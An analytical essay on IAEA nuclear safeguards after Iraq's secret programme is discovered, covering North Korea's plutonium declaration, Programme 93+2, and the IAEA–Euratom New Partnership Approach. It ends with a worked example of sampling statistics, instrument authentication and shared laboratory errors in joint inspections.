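Before the war the IAEA inspected two reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha. Thorne wrote that these areas took up "not much more than a quarter of the site". Inspectors counted and measured what Iraq had declared there and compared it with the accounts. The IAEA's agreement, like Euratom's, limited routine inspections to specified strategic points, so inspectors normally could not enter neighbouring buildings.

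Some of the secret work went on at Tuwaitha itself. Iraqi scientists there tried to enrich uranium by chemical methods and worked on gaseous diffusion, which separates the isotopes by forcing uranium gas through a porous barrier. The diffusion group later moved to Rashdiya, on the outskirts of Baghdad. As the programme grew, it spread to other sites, where the inspectors had no accounts to check. Al Jesira produced uranium compounds for enrichment, Tarmiya housed the calutrons and Al Furat was to make centrifuges. Iraq built Al Atheer partly to develop the weapon.

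Iraq's 400 tonnes appeared in neither the book inventory nor the physical inventory, so the declared balance did not reveal them, and better scales at the IRT-5000 would not have changed that.

The IAEA also had little information. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but Thorne recalled that nobody had hard information and that national governments held what little was known beyond the speculation. A Stanford paper, *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, describes the programme as suspected but grossly underestimated. Governments with satellites and spies had not grasped its scale either, so blaming the inspectors alone would be unfair.

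After the war, inspectors relied on intelligence for much of their search. In September 1991 the sixth inspection team used it to find records of the weapons project in two buildings in central Baghdad. Rolf Ekéus, who headed the Special Commission, told the Iraq Inquiry that the United States had provided the data used to locate the documents. Iraqi officials detained the team in a car park from 24 to 28 September for refusing to give the papers back. One of the papers, a progress report, described work on a neutron initiator, which would start the chain reaction in an implosion weapon.

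### Correct accounts and missing ones

The discoveries look alike in a list of Iraq's violations, but they expose different weaknesses in safeguards:

| What Iraq did | State of the declared accounts | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched undeclared uranium at undeclared plants | Incomplete, though the declared fuel was present | Satellite images, trade records, intelligence, access to undeclared sites |
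| Separated plutonium after secretly irradiating fuel in a declared reactor | Incomplete, with the irradiation missing from a declared reactor's records | Closer checks on how declared facilities were used |
| Planned to seize safeguarded fuel | Correct, because Iraq had not yet taken the fuel | Frequent counts of the fuel |

In the plutonium case, Iraq left material out of its declaration. This was a failure of completeness, but it occurred where inspectors already had access, so ordinary inspections have a part in checking completeness. A state can use a declared machine for undeclared work, and checking only that the declared stock is present will miss it.

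Iraq belonged to no regional body like Euratom. Its government kept the accounts and the IAEA checked the declared fuel itself, so the case is no evidence that Euratom measured badly. A regional inspectorate that visited the same buildings and measured every fuel element perfectly would also have found that the fuel was there. An inspectorate with Euratom's right to enter any relevant place might have done better, but only if its inspectors had known where to look.

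### North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the IAEA received its first declaration in May. North Korea reported that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon laboratory where the separation took place.

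The analysis dated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again in the purified plutonium. After t years, leaving aside the much slower decay of americium itself, the ratio between them is

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1.

The ratio is about 5 per cent for plutonium separated one year before the measurement, about 10 per cent after two years and about 16 per cent after three. If every sample had come from a single round of separation in 1990, as North Korea claimed, they should all have been the same age. The results instead pointed to several rounds over about three years. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either, so North Korea had probably separated more than it had reported. The samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

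In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding undeclared waste, and North Korea refused. In April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. Five years later the IAEA's General Conference was still urging North Korea to preserve the information needed to verify its initial report, according to an account by the Acronym Institute.

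In North Korea, then, the IAEA uncovered an incomplete declaration by measuring declared material. This strongly supports the duty in Article 3 of the Euratom agreement to make independent measurements, because an agency that had only checked North Korea's arithmetic would have recorded 90 grams. The method worked because the undeclared plutonium had passed through a laboratory where inspectors could take samples. They would have learned nothing from it about a plant like Tarmiya that they had never entered.

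### What the Board decided in 1992

In February 1992, before North Korea had submitted its declaration, the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency must provide assurance that states' declarations are both correct and complete. Iraq had shown that the inspectors' usual statement about declared material might not cover all the material in a country.

The Board also reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections. The standard agreement already allowed these when information from the state and from routine inspections was not enough for the agency to do its job. The Board confirmed that the IAEA could seek access to additional information and locations, although it expected such inspections to be rare. Governments had been uneasy about them. In September 1991 Iraq's representative complained that some governors had rejected a draft resolution on South Africa because it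 mentioned special inspections. He was not a neutral witness, but nobody at the meeting contradicted him on this point. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 showed that the IAEA could ask for access but needed the Security Council to put pressure on a government that refused.

The Board's other decision concerned when states had to report new plants. Under the earlier rules, a state normally had to send the IAEA design information no later than 180 days before a plant first received nuclear material, so a government could spend years building an enrichment plant without reporting it. The Board now wanted the information as soon as a government decided to build or authorised construction. Iraq would presumably have ignored this rule, but under the old one it could have argued that it did not yet have to report the unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat. The earlier deadline makes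 an unreported building site a breach in itself, so the IAEA can object before uranium arrives.

### Was the weakness legal or practical?

In a February 1995 report to the Board, which appears in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1995), the agency argued that it had always been responsible for checking that states' declarations were complete. The drafters of the standard agreement had considered the problem and had covered material that a state should declare as well as material that it did declare. Before Iraq, the system had only a limited ability to check completeness, for reasons that were "practical, rather than legal".

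Canada's governor had taken much the same view in September 1991. He told the Board that the concepts and practices of the standard agreement were not to blame, because Iraq had set out to evade its commitments. He also warned that inspectors had gained their powers there because Iraq had lost a war of aggression, and that this might not happen in the next case.

The IAEA was right about its responsibilities but only partly right about its powers. Routine inspectors could not legally leave the strategic points to look around the rest of Tuwaitha. A special inspection might have given them access, but the agency needed grounds to request one, and in practice it had little beyond rumour before 1991. The IAEA also had an interest in reading the agreement broadly, because it could then strengthen inspections without asking every government to accept new obligations. In its own report, the agency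 conceded that any measure going beyond the existing agreements would need new undertakings from the states concerned.

The broad reading has lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) states that agreements of this type empower the IAEA to detect undeclared nuclear material and activities.

### Programme 93+2

By 1993 the IAEA had adopted some reforms piecemeal, including a scheme for reporting certain nuclear imports and exports. That April its expert advisory group on safeguards recommended a broader set, and in June the Board asked for concrete proposals. The secretariat responded in December with Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years it was meant to take.

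The programme aimed to give the IAEA a better chance of finding undeclared activities while keeping its checks on declared material effective and holding down their cost. The agency's staff divided the work into seven tasks and assessed each proposed measure on technical, financial and legal grounds. Twenty member states helped by hosting field trials, developing methods or lending experts. The proposals mostly concerned access to information about a country's nuclear activities and to sites for inspection. Blix reported to the Security Council in 1995 that the IAEA had also introduced environmental sampling, which looks for traces of nuclear work on surfaces and in the surroundings.

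The IAEA continued to rely on accountancy after Iraq. The 1995 report called it the "cornerstone" of safeguards and described it as reliable for declared material and plants. This held in Iraq, where the declared fuel was there when inspectors went back for it. The report also said that it is harder to design a system that gives assurance about undeclared activities than one that verifies declared material. Even a search that finds nothing leaves some doubt about the places inspectors did not look.

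In March 1995 the Board endorsed the programme's general direction, although some governors had reservations about some of the measures. In June the secretariat split the proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures that the secretariat believed existing agreements already allowed, and the Board urged states to cooperate with them. Part 2 needed new legal authority and led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. For Europe, the programme also raised the question of how the IAEA should work with regional systems such as Euratom.

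Budget limits also shaped the reforms. The IAEA's budget had barely grown in real terms since the late 1980s, while new agreements, including those with Argentina and Brazil, added to the material and plants it had to safeguard. The agency could not afford to search for secret plants on top of all its existing work, so the 1995 report proposed that new measures should allow it to reduce or drop some of the old ones.

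## Why did IAEA inspections in Europe fall after Iraq?

In September 1991, the same month Iraqi officials held an IAEA team in a Baghdad car park, the agency and Euratom set up a working group on closer cooperation in Europe. Its proposals became the New Partnership Approach, which the two bodies signed in Brussels on 28 April 1992. By early 1995 the IAEA was spending less than half as much inspection time in Euratom's non-nuclear states as it had in 1990 and 1991.

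The IAEA cut inspections in Europe even though it had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a country it inspected regularly, and its Board had reaffirmed in February 1992 that the agency must check whether declarations are complete. The inspection time it cut had never been spent looking for secret plants, and much of it had duplicated Euratom's work at declared ones.

### What two inspectorates cost

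Thorstensen and Chitumbo, officials in the IAEA department that carried out the inspections, set out the case against the old arrangements in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995). Their main evidence came from the plants that make reactor fuel. These plants took 60 per cent of the inspection effort under the 1973 agreement, but they were only seven of the 129 facilities that the new approach was to cover.

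They gave figures for three of these plants. Two made mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, and the third made ordinary low-enriched uranium fuel.

| Plant | Old regime | IAEA person-days a year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mixed-oxide plant | Joint team | about 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide plant | Joint team | about 410 | 290 (in 1993) |
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | Observation | 450 | 65 |
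| All plants in the states concerned | Both | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

Before the change, these three plants took about 1,500 person-days, half of the IAEA's total in those states. Thorstensen and Chitumbo called them extreme cases.

The uranium plant is the oddest of the three. The observation regime should have limited the agency's work there, but a day of observing uses as much of the budget as a day of measuring. The 450 person-days were enough to keep more than one IAEA inspector at the plant every day of the year, even though it handled only low-enriched uranium.

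The IAEA's and Euratom's laboratory work also overlapped. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis during inspections in Euratom states. The two officials assumed that Euratom took at least as many, for a total of more than 600, and judged that about half would have been enough. Both sets came from the same batches, so the second set was mainly a check on the other body's laboratory. The officials' estimate leaves out the value of that check.

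The two bodies also did most of their research separately, and each was developing its own video surveillance system. When they reviewed their arrangements in 1991, they concluded that the IAEA was inspecting Euratom's plants far more intensively than plants elsewhere.

### What changed after 1992

The working group recommended abolishing both the observation regime and the joint teams. In their place, the IAEA and Euratom agreed to plan inspections together, use the same instruments and methods, share laboratories, and replace inspectors with equipment where they could. They also made "one job, one person" the general rule, with quality checks so that both bodies could use the result. The joint teams had already worked this way on some tasks.

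The working arrangements took much longer to settle than the principles. A technical group began work on them in July 1992, but the IAEA and Euratom did not agree new procedures for their Liaison Committee until November 1993. That month the British minister Tim Eggar told Parliament in a written answer that negotiations on the approach were still going on (Hansard, 1993).

For the 40 light-water reactors that did not use mixed-oxide fuel, the IAEA and Euratom agreed on one stocktaking a year, three interim inspections at quarterly intervals, and extra visits when spent fuel left the site. One inspector from either organisation could carry out a quarterly inspection alone, or the two organisations could share the inspections equally. With an equal split, each would do 60 of the 120 interim inspections a year. In early 1995 they were still testing this arrangement at selected reactors, so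 it can explain little of the fall in IAEA inspections up to then.

The uranium fuel plants had one stocktaking and at most five interim inspections a year, normally with one inspector at each. One mixed-oxide plant had inspectors present continuously, and the plan was to install measuring equipment and cut their presence to four or five days a month. The IAEA expected its effort there to fall from about 410 person-days to 150 once all the equipment was in place. A camera that runs all year adds no person-days, so the count could fall sharply while the IAEA still received a continuous record from the plant.

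### How large was the cut?

The fall from 3,000 person-days to 1,200 is 60 per cent, but two large plants closed during the same period. In its February 1995 report to the Board, known as GOV/2784, the IAEA put the reduction at about 50 per cent "with appropriate corrections for facility closures". It did not publish the correction. If the agency left the closed plants out of the earlier total, their share C follows from

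(3,000 − C) × 0.5 = 1,200, so C = 600 person-days.

On this reading, the closures account for a third of the fall and the new approach for the other 1,200 person-days. If the 50 per cent instead refers to the original total, the new approach saved about 1,500 person-days and the closures only 300. The published figures are too rounded to show which reading is correct, but on either one, most of the reduction came from the new approach.

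Some of the remaining drop in inspections may have had little to do with cooperation. At the first mixed-oxide plant, the IAEA saved about 320 person-days a year by abandoning a scheme for tracking individual mixes of fuel through production. The plant was not fully operating at the time, so inspectors would probably have had less to do there anyway.

Inspections also fell because the IAEA stopped visiting small facilities more often than its own criteria required. These criteria are internal rules that set how often inspectors must visit each kind of plant and what they must check. The agency could have made this change without Euratom as a partner.

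According to the IAEA, the reduction did not relax the requirement that it draw its own independent conclusions, but the agency did not compare how likely inspectors were to catch a diversion before and after 1992. The reduction does look reasonable for declared material, because so much of the earlier effort was a second check of the same items. It made little difference for undeclared plants, since neither the earlier 3,000 person-days nor the later 1,200 included a search beyond the declared sites.

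### Where partnership ends

Blix explained the agreement to the Board in June 1992, two months after signing it. He assumed that member states would accept a genuine partnership but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". An equal partnership had to guarantee the IAEA access to all the information it needed and let it draw independent conclusions and reach the degree of assurance that its own goals required.

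The phrase "we assume" suggests that Blix expected some governments to worry about delegation and wanted to answer them in advance, but it does not show that any had complained.

GOV/2784 turned his distinction into a rule for cooperation with any national or regional inspectorate. The IAEA proposed that the other body could carry out activities that made the agency's own inspections cheaper or more effective, or that the two could do selected inspection tasks jointly. Joint work had to give the agency all the results it needed and ensure that they were valid, and the agency still had to draw its own conclusions.

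The reactor scheme shows that the rule leaves a lot unspecified. Thorstensen and Chitumbo wrote that under the new approach the IAEA "performs all the required activities to meet its safeguards criteria". Yet they described quarterly inspections that one Euratom inspector could carry out alone, including installing and removing sealed surveillance cameras. If the criteria require these inspections, Euratom performs some of the required activities when its inspector works alone.

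The two statements are consistent only if the IAEA's essential task is to obtain and judge the evidence, and either body may change the camera. Staff from both organisations reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg, so the IAEA still took part in judging the evidence. Whether the arrangement is partnership or delegation therefore depends on whether the IAEA can tell that the recordings are genuine. If it cannot, a quarterly inspection by Euratom alone is delegation, whatever term the agreement uses.

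GOV/2784 also explained why the IAEA checks the accounts that operators keep rather than maintaining its own records of all the material. The IAEA considered separate records expensive and intrusive, with "little, if any, perceived gain in effectiveness". This argument applies to any set of accounts, including Euratom's.

### How much did Iraq have to do with it?

The agency learned of Iraq's enrichment programme in the summer of 1991 and the working group began in September, so the discovery could have influenced the group, but the dates alone are little evidence that it did. The waste the group was set up to deal with was older. The sample count comes from 1990, the inspection totals from 1990 and 1991, and the duty to avoid unnecessary duplication from 1973. Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not mention Iraq in their account of how the approach began.

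Blix told the governors in March 1995, during the Board's debate on Programme 93+2, the reforms that followed Iraq, that the Board itself had demanded a stronger and more cost-effective safeguards system. He said that this demand arose "even before the discoveries made in Iraq" and grew afterwards. Poland's governor said instead that the Board had asked for reform because it had concluded, following the events in Iraq, that safeguards needed strengthening. The chairman said that the subject had been on the agenda for nearly four years, or since about the middle of 1991, which is consistent with either account. All three were speaking of safeguards in general, so their recollections are only indirect evidence about the agreement with Euratom.

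The content of the New Partnership Approach is better evidence. Iraq had shown that the agency lacked information about undeclared sites and access to them. A European agreement designed to fix this would have given inspectors wider access or new kinds of information. The 1992 arrangement instead offered shared laboratories, common instruments, joint training and fewer inspectors, all of which concern declared plants. In a 1993 answer to Parliament, Eggar likewise presented it as a way to improve cost-effectiveness and rationalise responsibilities between the two bodies.

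Iraq mattered more to what happened next. The IAEA now had to fund the search for undeclared activities with savings from its existing inspections, and the agreement with Euratom was the best example in GOV/2784 of a saving already made. The agency used technical elements of the European approach in its field trials in Sweden and Finland. Thorstensen and Chitumbo cite safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, another new demand of the early 1990s, as their example of where the resources saved in Europe went, so the agency did not simply move those savings into the search for secret plants.

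The reformers also thought that the IAEA could inspect declared reactors less often if it got better at finding secret plants. A state needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium in irradiated fuel, so if the agency were confident that a country had no secret one, missing spent fuel would be a less urgent danger. In 1993 the IAEA spent about $7 million in direct costs, and more than $16 million including overheads, on interim inspections at reactors. It estimated that doubling the time allowed for detecting a diversion of spent fuel would save about $3 million a year in direct costs.

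This reasoning cannot explain the fall in Europe between 1992 and 1995, because the agency had not yet acted on it. In May 1995 its secretariat had only one change to the detection times in mind, a shorter time for plutonium and highly enriched uranium metal. European inspections fell because the IAEA and Euratom stopped duplicating each other's work. Iraq probably made governments keener on the savings, but the case for the reform would have been much the same without it.

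### What other governments said

In the 1960s, opponents of self-inspection worried that a privilege for Euratom would encourage other groups of states to demand one. The New Partnership Approach might have revived that fear, and governors had a chance to raise it in the Board's two debates on Programme 93+2 in 1995.

In March, Pakistan's governor came close to attacking the European arrangement when he said that the agency should guard against any step that seemed discriminatory or that sorted countries into "reliable" and "unreliable". But he did not mention Euratom, and his examples concerned information from third parties, which he feared could be biased in favour of the views of powerful states. Of the three groups of measures in GOV/2784, he preferred the one on making better use of the existing system, which included closer cooperation with regional inspectorates.

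Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, asked for measures that would apply equitably to all the member states concerned, and so did South Africa. In June Canada's governor rejected "a la carte" safeguards and warned against a two-tier system. He was talking about the legal instruments for the new measures, which some states might accept while others kept only their old agreements. None of these statements was an objection to the IAEA's arrangement with Euratom, though a government with these views could have objected to it on the same grounds.

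Europeans asked for different treatment. In June the French governor, speaking for the European Union, asked the agency to consider Euratom's role and to distinguish between national and regional systems, because it would probably collaborate more extensively with regional ones. Germany wanted particular attention paid to Euratom's involvement when the new measures were applied in the Union.

GOV/2784 used one abbreviation for state and regional accounting systems and applied the same conditions to both. The French request therefore went further than the IAEA had. The French governor supported it with a prediction about collaboration but did not argue that regional inspectors are more trustworthy.

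He also said that the IAEA should continue to receive details of the organisation, resources and working methods of Euratom's inspectorate, so that it would have full information on nuclear accounting in the Union. European governments were offering openness about the inspectorate while asking for closer collaboration. This openness would have surprised the American officials whom Euratom had kept away from its records in the 1960s.

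Euratom's plants had been receiving more IAEA inspection than comparable plants elsewhere, and the reduction brought them closer to the normal level. This may be one reason the cut itself caused so little friction in these debates. A cut that took European plants well below that level would have been much harder to defend.

Some governors had argued in the March debate that safeguards should rest on mutual trust. Blix replied that the system "was not based on confidence - it was supposed to create it", and that this confidence depended on the scope and reliability of verification. By that standard, the agency may inspect less if a partner's work is good and the agency can test it, but a partner's reputation for honesty is not enough.

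### Argentina, Brazil and the conditions for a second partner

Euratom was no longer the only regional inspectorate. Argentina and Brazil had created ABACC, a joint agency that accounts for and inspects nuclear material in both countries. The two states and ABACC had a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, called the Quadripartite Agreement. In March 1995, Brazil's governor told the IAEA Board that Brazil's parliament would be reluctant to revise the agreement so soon after ratifying it.

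Argentina wanted more cooperation, and its governor said his country was ready to work with the IAEA and ABACC, in full transparency, to pursue their common goals more efficiently. He called this a political commitment and asked that future documents reflect it. In June Brazil's governor also offered closer cooperation and asked the agency to consider his country's views when negotiating with individual states and with regional and bilateral organisations.

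The IAEA was willing in principle to extend the European terms elsewhere, but not automatically. GOV/2784 explained that the New Partnership Approach drew on many years of experience with Euratom, and that similar cooperation elsewhere would depend on each system's "capabilities and functions" and its transparency. The May report added that the partner had to be willing to take part. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the agency could extend elements of the approach if the partner was technically capable enough for the IAEA to use its work and still reach independent conclusions.

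Their list of what Euratom could do shows how demanding this might be. Euratom had more than 30 years' experience and kept inspectors at plants continuously or intermittently. It measured material, verified flows, drew up sampling plans, evaluated material balances and followed up discrepancies. It also had its own laboratories, seals, computer services and training. ABACC was set up in 1991, so although Argentina and Brazil could offer goodwill and openness at once, they did not yet have decades of results for the IAEA to compare with its own.

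Before deciding how much work it could share with a partner inspectorate, the IAEA wanted to know what that inspectorate could do and how often it inspected. It proposed that every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement complete a questionnaire on its accounting system's staff and technical resources, legal authority, operational capability, information holdings and administrative structure. States would also describe the scope and timing of their own inspections.

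Experience in Sweden and Finland suggests that an inspectorate's capability mattered more than whether it was regional. Both countries had national systems and no regional inspectorate when the field trials were planned, and the agency could still use technical elements of the European approach there. Each country's authorities estimated that the tested measures would reduce their own total inspection effort by about 20 per cent, even after counting the extra work the measures required. But both countries had competent authorities that wanted the trials to succeed. Pakistan's governor fairly objected that the countries hosting field trials were hardly representative of the states where the agency would have to apply the results. He was speaking of the new measures as a whole, but the doubt applies equally to shared inspections.

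The IAEA's conditions require a partner to be capable, open and willing, but not independent of the governments whose plants it inspects, although independence had dominated the argument in the 1960s. A national accounting office that answers to its own government could qualify, as the trials in Sweden and Finland showed. The agency could leave independence out only because it insisted on reaching its own conclusions. If it had accepted a partner's findings as final, it would have needed to know who controlled the partner. Working with a partner that was not independent therefore depended on the agency testing the evidence itself, with tests good enough to catch the partner's mistakes or lies.

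## How can a conclusion be independent if measurements are shared?

Under the New Partnership Approach, a Euratom inspector may carry out an inspection task alone and give the IAEA the result. For its conclusion to be independent, the IAEA has to test such results before relying on them. A hypothetical inspection shows how.

The operator of a hypothetical store in the European Union declares 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. Someone has emptied four of them, refilled them with a harmless powder of the same weight and left the records alone. The missing 8 kg is one significant quantity. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, because the operator still counts 200 cans and reports them all as full. According to the IAEA's glossary, the only way to detect this kind of theft is to measure the cans that lost material and compare the results with the declaration.

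### Who draws the numbers

Before the inspection, Euratom sends the IAEA the operator's list of cans. The IAEA can compare the list with its own inventory in Vienna, but it compiles that inventory from Euratom's reports. The IAEA's half-yearly statements of book inventory do not imply that it has verified the figures. A match between the list and the inventory shows only that the operator has been consistent.

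During an inspection, an inspector from either body counts the cans and reads their identity numbers. If four cans had disappeared, the inspector would notice, unless the operator had borrowed four full ones from another plant. The IAEA guards against borrowing by inspecting both plants at once or arriving at short notice on a random date. Euratom can help, because it knows what each plant holds and has staff to send to the second one. But the IAEA needs to be sure that neither operator learned the date early.

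The inspectors then choose which cans to measure. The Protocol that the IAEA published with the 1973 agreement requires the two bodies to agree in advance on techniques for random selection. Even a good technique is not enough if the operator learns too soon which cans were chosen. The store still contains 392 kg of plutonium, enough to fill 196 of the 200 cans. An operator who knew the chosen numbers the night before could refill those cans from the others and pass an inspection of up to 196 cans.

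The IAEA cannot tell from a list of numbers whether someone picked them at random, so it has to make the draw itself or share in it in a way that Euratom cannot steer. One simple method would be for an IAEA inspector and a Euratom inspector to each write down a secret number, reveal the two numbers together and use their sum to start the random draw. The draw would be fair as long as at least one of the inspectors was honest.

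### How many cans to check

The IAEA's basic formula for the number of checks is

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items, D is the smallest number that someone must empty to obtain the target amount, and β is the accepted chance of missing the loss. Here N is 200 and D is 4, because each can holds 2 kg. The formula comes from a simple approximation. Any one empty can escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all four escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^4. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. If the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing the loss, then

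n = 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) ≈ 105.4,

so they must check 106 cans.

That is more than half the store, because four cans are enough for a bomb and a small sample would probably miss all of them. The IAEA commonly works to detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high. Reaching them in this store would take 11, 32 and 88 checks.

The formula assumes that every can holds the same amount and that measuring an empty can always reveals that it is empty. The IAEA distinguishes the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of recognising it as defective. If inspectors recognised only half of the empty cans they measured, 106 checks would detect the theft about 71 per cent of the time instead of 95.

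A careful thief would take a little from many cans. The same formula then gives very different answers:

| How the 8 kg leaves the store | Cans affected | Checks for 95% detection | What each check must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the plutonium from four cans | 4 | 106 | An empty can |
| Half the plutonium from eight cans | 8 | 63 | A can half empty |
| 40 g from every can | 200 | 3 | A shortfall of 2 per cent |

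In the last case one check would be enough, because every can is short of material. The figure of 3 comes from the approximation. The inspectors cannot know in advance which method the thief used, so they use a quick instrument for most of the checks and slower, more accurate ones for a few.

### One job, one person

Under the "one job, one person" rule, only one inspector measures each can. Suppose the IAEA's inspector measures 30 of the 106 cans and Euratom's inspector measures the other 76.

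If Euratom's results are sound, the inspection has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft. If the IAEA can vouch only for its own 30 checks, the chance is

1 − (170 × 169 × 168 × 167) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.48.

A government that trusts Euratom can use the first probability, but one that gives Euratom's results no weight has to use the second. The old objection to self-inspection is that the IAEA reports to both governments, so its assurance should not depend on what either thinks of Euratom.

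The 48 per cent figure also depends on chance deciding which inspector measures which can. If Euratom's inspector could choose, a dishonest one would take the four empty cans and leave the IAEA with 30 full ones. The IAEA would then find no empty cans, so it needs to control the division of work as well as the original draw.

Repeated inspections would help. If the IAEA drew a new sample of 30 cans every quarter, its own checks would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding the empty cans by the fourth visit. But a country with a conversion plant ready could turn plutonium oxide into weapon parts in one to three weeks, so the fourth visit might be far too late.

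Thorstensen and Chitumbo wrote that the IAEA and Euratom would supplement the rule with "quality control measures" so that each could reach its own conclusions, but they do not specify the measures. The obvious one is for an IAEA inspector to remeasure some of the cans Euratom measured, which would detect some faults much better than others.

If Euratom's counter misread every can badly, the IAEA would quickly discover this by remeasuring one or two cans on a good instrument. Remeasuring is much less likely to expose deliberately false results for only a few cans. On average, Euratom's 76 cans would include one or two of the four empty ones, and an IAEA inspector who remeasured ten of the 76 would have a 13 per cent chance of picking any particular empty can. Those ten would bring the agency's own total to 40 cans and raise its own chance of detection from 48 to 59 per cent. Measuring ten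 cans that nobody had yet measured would raise it by exactly the same amount.

Euratom also checks its own work. *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that Euratom's safeguards directorate decided to bring its activities under one management system, as part of an effort to make its results more reliable. Such a system should reduce honest mistakes, and the IAEA could reasonably give Euratom credit for it, but it would not reassure a government that suspects Euratom of shielding an operator.

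### Making the instrument trustworthy

Euratom's 76 checks could also count toward an independent conclusion if they used an instrument whose readings neither body can alter. Authentication means checking that data come from the right instrument and that nobody has changed them. In a digital instrument, a sealed unit can compute a short code from each reading and a secret key. If someone without the key changes the reading, the code will no longer match.

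If the IAEA and Euratom shared an instrument and both held the secret key used to authenticate its readings, either could forge a reading that the other would accept. A digital signature avoids this because only the instrument holds the signing key. The two bodies use a second key that can check signatures but cannot create them.

If all of Euratom's readings carried signatures, the IAEA would know that the counter had produced them. It would still need to know which can was on the counter each time, perhaps from a camera above it. With both, the agency could include the 76 checks as well as its own 30, and its chance of detection would return to 95 per cent.

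The IAEA's definition of a compromised instrument supports this view of independence. If someone has compromised a component critical to an instrument's security, its data "cannot be used to make independent measurements or observations" for safeguards conclusions. The definition does not mention whose inspector operated the instrument, so an IAEA inspector who used a compromised counter would not have an independent measurement either.

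The IAEA also has to trust the instrument's design. Before authorising a new type of equipment for use, the agency checks that it works as designed and reviews its security weaknesses, sometimes with outside experts. When the agency shares equipment with a state, a regional authority or an operator, the authorisation covers only specified situations. A joint use arrangement sets out any extra measures needed to protect the independence of the agency's conclusions.

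### Samples, laboratories and shared errors

A quick neutron count can identify an empty can but may miss a 2 per cent shortfall. To detect a shortfall that small, inspectors weigh the can and send a small sample to a laboratory. The operator's staff usually take the sample, and an inspector from the IAEA or Euratom watches and seals the container. Chemists then dissolve the material, measure how much of it is plutonium, and combine the result with the weight of the can's contents.

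The sample must be typical of the whole can. If the thief had put good plutonium oxide on top and filler underneath, a scoop from the top would pass. Two laboratories that each analysed half of that scoop would agree, but both would be wrong about the can. The IAEA therefore has to control how the operator mixes the contents and takes the sample, or be able to rely on an inspector who watched.

The IAEA has its own nuclear material laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and also uses member-state laboratories that it has qualified for the work. Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA can test a laboratory it shares with Euratom by sending material of known composition. The test is much better if the laboratory cannot tell which vials come from the IAEA's stock and which come from a plant.

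Removing the labels would also make it harder for a laboratory to lie. A chemist who wanted to protect the operator of the store would need to know which vial came from a can with missing material. If the IAEA numbered the vials and kept the key, the chemist could only falsify results at random and would risk falsifying one of the test samples.

Honest bodies that share instruments also share their errors. Suppose that both use a counter that reads 2 per cent high, because the reference item used to calibrate it contained less plutonium than its certificate stated. In the store where every can has lost 40 g, each can contains 1.96 kg and the counter shows

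1.96 × 1.02 ≈ 2.00 kg.

Every can's reading matches its declaration. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the error, because it is systematic and raises every reading by 2 per cent. Two inspectors using the same counter would confidently reach the same wrong conclusion.

The solution is to use an instrument or method that does not depend on the same reference item. Calorimetry, for example, measures the heat that plutonium gives off. Hydrogen in a can does not change that heat, though it can distort a neutron count. But both methods need the proportions of the plutonium isotopes to convert their readings into kilograms, so an error in those proportions could make both results wrong.

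Laboratory measurements can have a more independent reference. The IAEA's laboratory can measure plutonium by coulometry, which converts all the plutonium in a solution from one chemical state to another and counts the electrons involved. This primary method does not rely on comparison with another plutonium standard, and the IAEA uses it particularly for reference materials. But the IAEA also gets some reference materials from laboratories in member states, so its standards are not entirely independent.

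Shared errors are a serious objection to having two inspectorates use the same counter and standards, but guarding against them takes little work. A calibration error affects every can, so the IAEA can find it with a handful of measurements on its own equipment. It does not need to duplicate all of Euratom's work, as it largely did before 1992.

### Cameras, seals and the review in Luxembourg

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything at every visit, so they rely on cameras and seals to establish that nothing has changed since the last measurement. At light-water reactors without mixed-oxide fuel, Euratom could install and remove the cameras on its own.

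The IAEA has to know both that a recording is authentic and where the camera was. An authentic recording of a spent fuel pool is no use if someone moved the camera to a different pool. The IAEA and Euratom therefore fitted the cameras with devices that indicated where inspectors had installed and removed them. In early 1995, while they were still testing the arrangements, they were developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems. Until that device was ready, the IAEA would have had weaker grounds for trusting that system's recordings if Euratom had handled the cameras alone.

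Even perfect authentication covers only what the camera recorded. If the operator replaced a fuel assembly with a dummy of the same shape while the camera was off, the authentic recording would still show a full pool. The IAEA therefore monitors whether its equipment is working and treats a gap in the record as a reason to check the material again. Where the fuel is difficult to remeasure, it normally uses two kinds of containment or surveillance, such as a seal and a camera.

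IAEA and Euratom staff reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. A camera that took a picture every ten minutes would produce nearly 13,000 in a quarter, so reviewers depend on software to pick out the pictures to examine. If both teams use the same software with the same settings, they are in effect doing one review. The IAEA could make its review independent by keeping a complete copy of the recordings and rerunning a random sample in Vienna with different settings.

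Some safeguards equipment can now send data straight from the plant to the IAEA, without going through Euratom, if the state agrees. Euratom can receive the same data, so neither body has to depend on the other to deliver them.

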